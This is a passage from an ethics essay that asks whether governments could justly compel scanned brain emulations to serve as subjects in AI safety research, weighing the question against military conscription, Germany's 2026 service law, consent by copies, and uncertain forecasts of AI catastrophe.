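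The argument is strongest in peacetime, because in a major war a government might be unable to raise enough money to hire everyone it needed. The commission accepted that conscription may have been necessary in the Second World War and recommended a standby draft that Congress could activate in an emergency.

Compelling emulations would also hide the harm done to them. The subjects would suffer pain or loss of life, while the laboratory's accounts might list little more than the electricity bill. Researchers who could run another copy for a few dollars might repeat a harmful test a thousand times when ten careful trials would be enough. If they needed consent, they would have to ask potential subjects how bad the test was. A subject facing deletion would have little use for pay, but it might accept money for the scanned person's family, or volunteer because it cared about the research.

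The commission also observed that conscription lets the majority in a democracy put an unfair share of the burden of defense on a minority. Drafting eight percent of young men still affects many parents who vote, but if a government needed to scan only one person in a million, hardly any voters would know someone who had been scanned.

### Germany's law on military service

Germany has recently tried to recruit volunteers before compelling anyone to serve. Since January 2026, under the military service modernization law (Wehrdienst-Modernisierungsgesetz), the armed forces have been sending young people who turn 18 a questionnaire about their interest in serving. Men who do not answer risk a fine of up to 250 euros, according to ntv's *Bundeswehr-Fragebogen* (2026).

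Men will also have to attend a medical and fitness examination, even if they have no interest in the army. ntv's *Bundeswehr beginnt mit Pflicht-Musterungen* (2026) reports that the examinations are due to start nationwide in July 2027, though the armed forces summoned hundreds of men this summer. Service is still voluntary, but the government could bring back conscription if too few people volunteer. ntv's *Immer mehr Verweigerungsanträge bei der Bundeswehr* (2026) reports that more and more people are applying for conscientious objector status as a precaution.

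Whether Germany will need a draft is still uncertain. *Offenbar wenig Interesse an neuem Wehrdienst* (2026) reported in June that the defense ministry had sent about 298,200 letters in five months and called the results positive, although the article's title means "apparently little interest in new military service." MOZ's *Wehrdienst* found that only one 18-year-old in five wanted to join, but that this might be enough. Deutschlandfunk's *Pistorius sieht Personalplanung der Bundeswehr auf gutem Weg* (2026) reported in November that defense minister Boris Pistorius said recruitment was exceeding the target in the military service law and Germany did not need conscription for now. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Umsetzung des Wehrdienst-Modernisierungsgesetzes* (2026) records that Die Linke, a left-wing party, has asked the government how it is carrying out the law.

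The German approach makes the case for compulsion depend on evidence that voluntary recruitment has failed, and it sets the government a target that others can check. A government that wanted to conscript emulations could be held to the same standard. It would have to say how many subjects the research needed, which might be very few, then ask for volunteers and publish the result.

### Whether one volunteer would be enough

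Armies draft people because they need so many of them. The United States drafted more than ten million men for the Second World War. Unlike a soldier, a willing emulation could be copied, so a single volunteer might supply a thousand research subjects. If just one person in a million were willing, a country of 80 million people would have about 80 volunteers.

The ability to copy a volunteer is a strong reason to think that research on emulations would need less compulsion than war does. But someone who volunteers to be harmed or deleted may be unusually brave, devoted to the cause or indifferent to death. A thousand copies of that person could mislead researchers who want to know how ordinary people would react to a change in their minds.

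How much it matters that volunteers are unusual depends on what the research is for. If the aim is to produce emulated AI safety researchers who will also be volunteers, then volunteers are the right people to study. Their unusualness is a greater problem if the government later wants to apply the results to everyone.

Brains also differ in ways unrelated to willingness. Suppose a seemingly harmless edit would cause seizures in one person in ten. If researchers test a thousand copies of one volunteer, there is only a 10 percent chance that the volunteer is someone who could have the seizures. If they test 30 different people, the chance of including at least one such person is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. Varied brains therefore matter a great deal for some studies, but the researchers in this example need only dozens of people, far fewer than an army does.

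For other experiments, copies of one person would be better than a varied group. A laboratory could start two identical copies, edit one and compare them, without the initial differences between subjects that complicate studies of biological people.

Withdrawal is harder to plan for when the subjects are copies of one volunteer. Each copy must be free to stop, because the original's consent does not count as theirs. Copies are likely to react alike, so if one finds the experiment unbearable after an hour, most of the others may too, and the laboratory could lose nearly all its subjects in an afternoon. With a thousand different people, some would probably continue when others left.

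The research project could start more copies to replace those that withdrew. If only one copy in five finished, it would need to start 5,000 to get 1,000 results, and would have to support the 4,000 that withdrew. Before doing that, the researchers should ask why so many were leaving. If four-fifths of the copies of an enthusiastic volunteer refuse to go on, the experiment is probably too harmful to impose on anyone else.

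Consent may not make every experiment acceptable either. In *Why Restrict Medical Effective Altruism?*, Quigley (2024) considers volunteers who let researchers infect them to test a vaccine, a practice many bioethicists opposed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Quigley concludes that the crucial question is how much harm researchers may do to such volunteers. With emulations, researchers would also have to ask how many times they may do that harm, since one volunteer's consent could lead to a thousand painful experiments.

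Copying might make compulsion less necessary than it is in war, but it would also make it easier. An army that relies on force has to find, transport and guard many unwilling men. A laboratory would need to capture only one person, and could then run as many unwilling copies as its computers allowed.

### An invasion under way and a disputed catastrophe

When Russian troops crossed the border in February 2022, Ukrainians knew they were being invaded. Forecasts of how the war would go were poor, but the government could see where the enemy was and could tell within weeks whether its defense was working.

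The case for compelling research against an AI catastrophe relies much more on forecasts than the case for conscription does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, a 20 percent chance that the research would be ready in time, and a 5 percent chance that it would then prevent the catastrophe. Together these give a 0.1 percent chance that the research saves everyone. A skeptic who puts each number at 1 percent gets one in a million, which is a thousand times lower. Neither side can show the other is wrong by observing the threat directly, as a country can when an enemy army gathers at its border.

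Even on the more hopeful figures, the research lowers each person's risk of death by only a tenth of a percentage point. If we compare individual complaints, as contractualists do, a copy facing certain deletion has a much stronger complaint than anyone it might save. The result would be different if extinction were certain without the experiment and the experiment were sure to work, because everyone else would then face death too.

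The number of people saved might also matter if it were large enough. Rüger reports that Frick would let one trapped miner die if the cost of rescuing him could instead pay for safety measures expected to save enough others, though Frick does not specify how many. On the hopeful figures, the research would save eight million people on average. But the government would be certain to harm subjects and would be relying on three guesses to justify it. If an experiment failed, officials could always argue that the next one might work. Repeated defeats are harder for an army to hide, and a war usually has a recognizable end.

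The best reason to act before the danger is certain is that a dangerous AI system might give no warning comparable to an invasion. By the time everyone agreed there was an emergency, it could be too late to start. The Gates Commission saw a similar problem with the draft, since civilians need months of training before they can fight. It wanted a draft system ready in advance, and volunteer reserves to respond first.

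But acting early also weakens the case for compulsion, because it gives a government years to look for volunteers. It could ask people now whether they would agree to be scanned, as Germany asks 18-year-olds about serving in the army. If it waited until the danger was beyond dispute, it would have a better argument for forcing people to take part but less time to learn from them. Running the subjects at a thousand times human speed might make up for the delay, provided researchers already knew the speed would not damage their minds.
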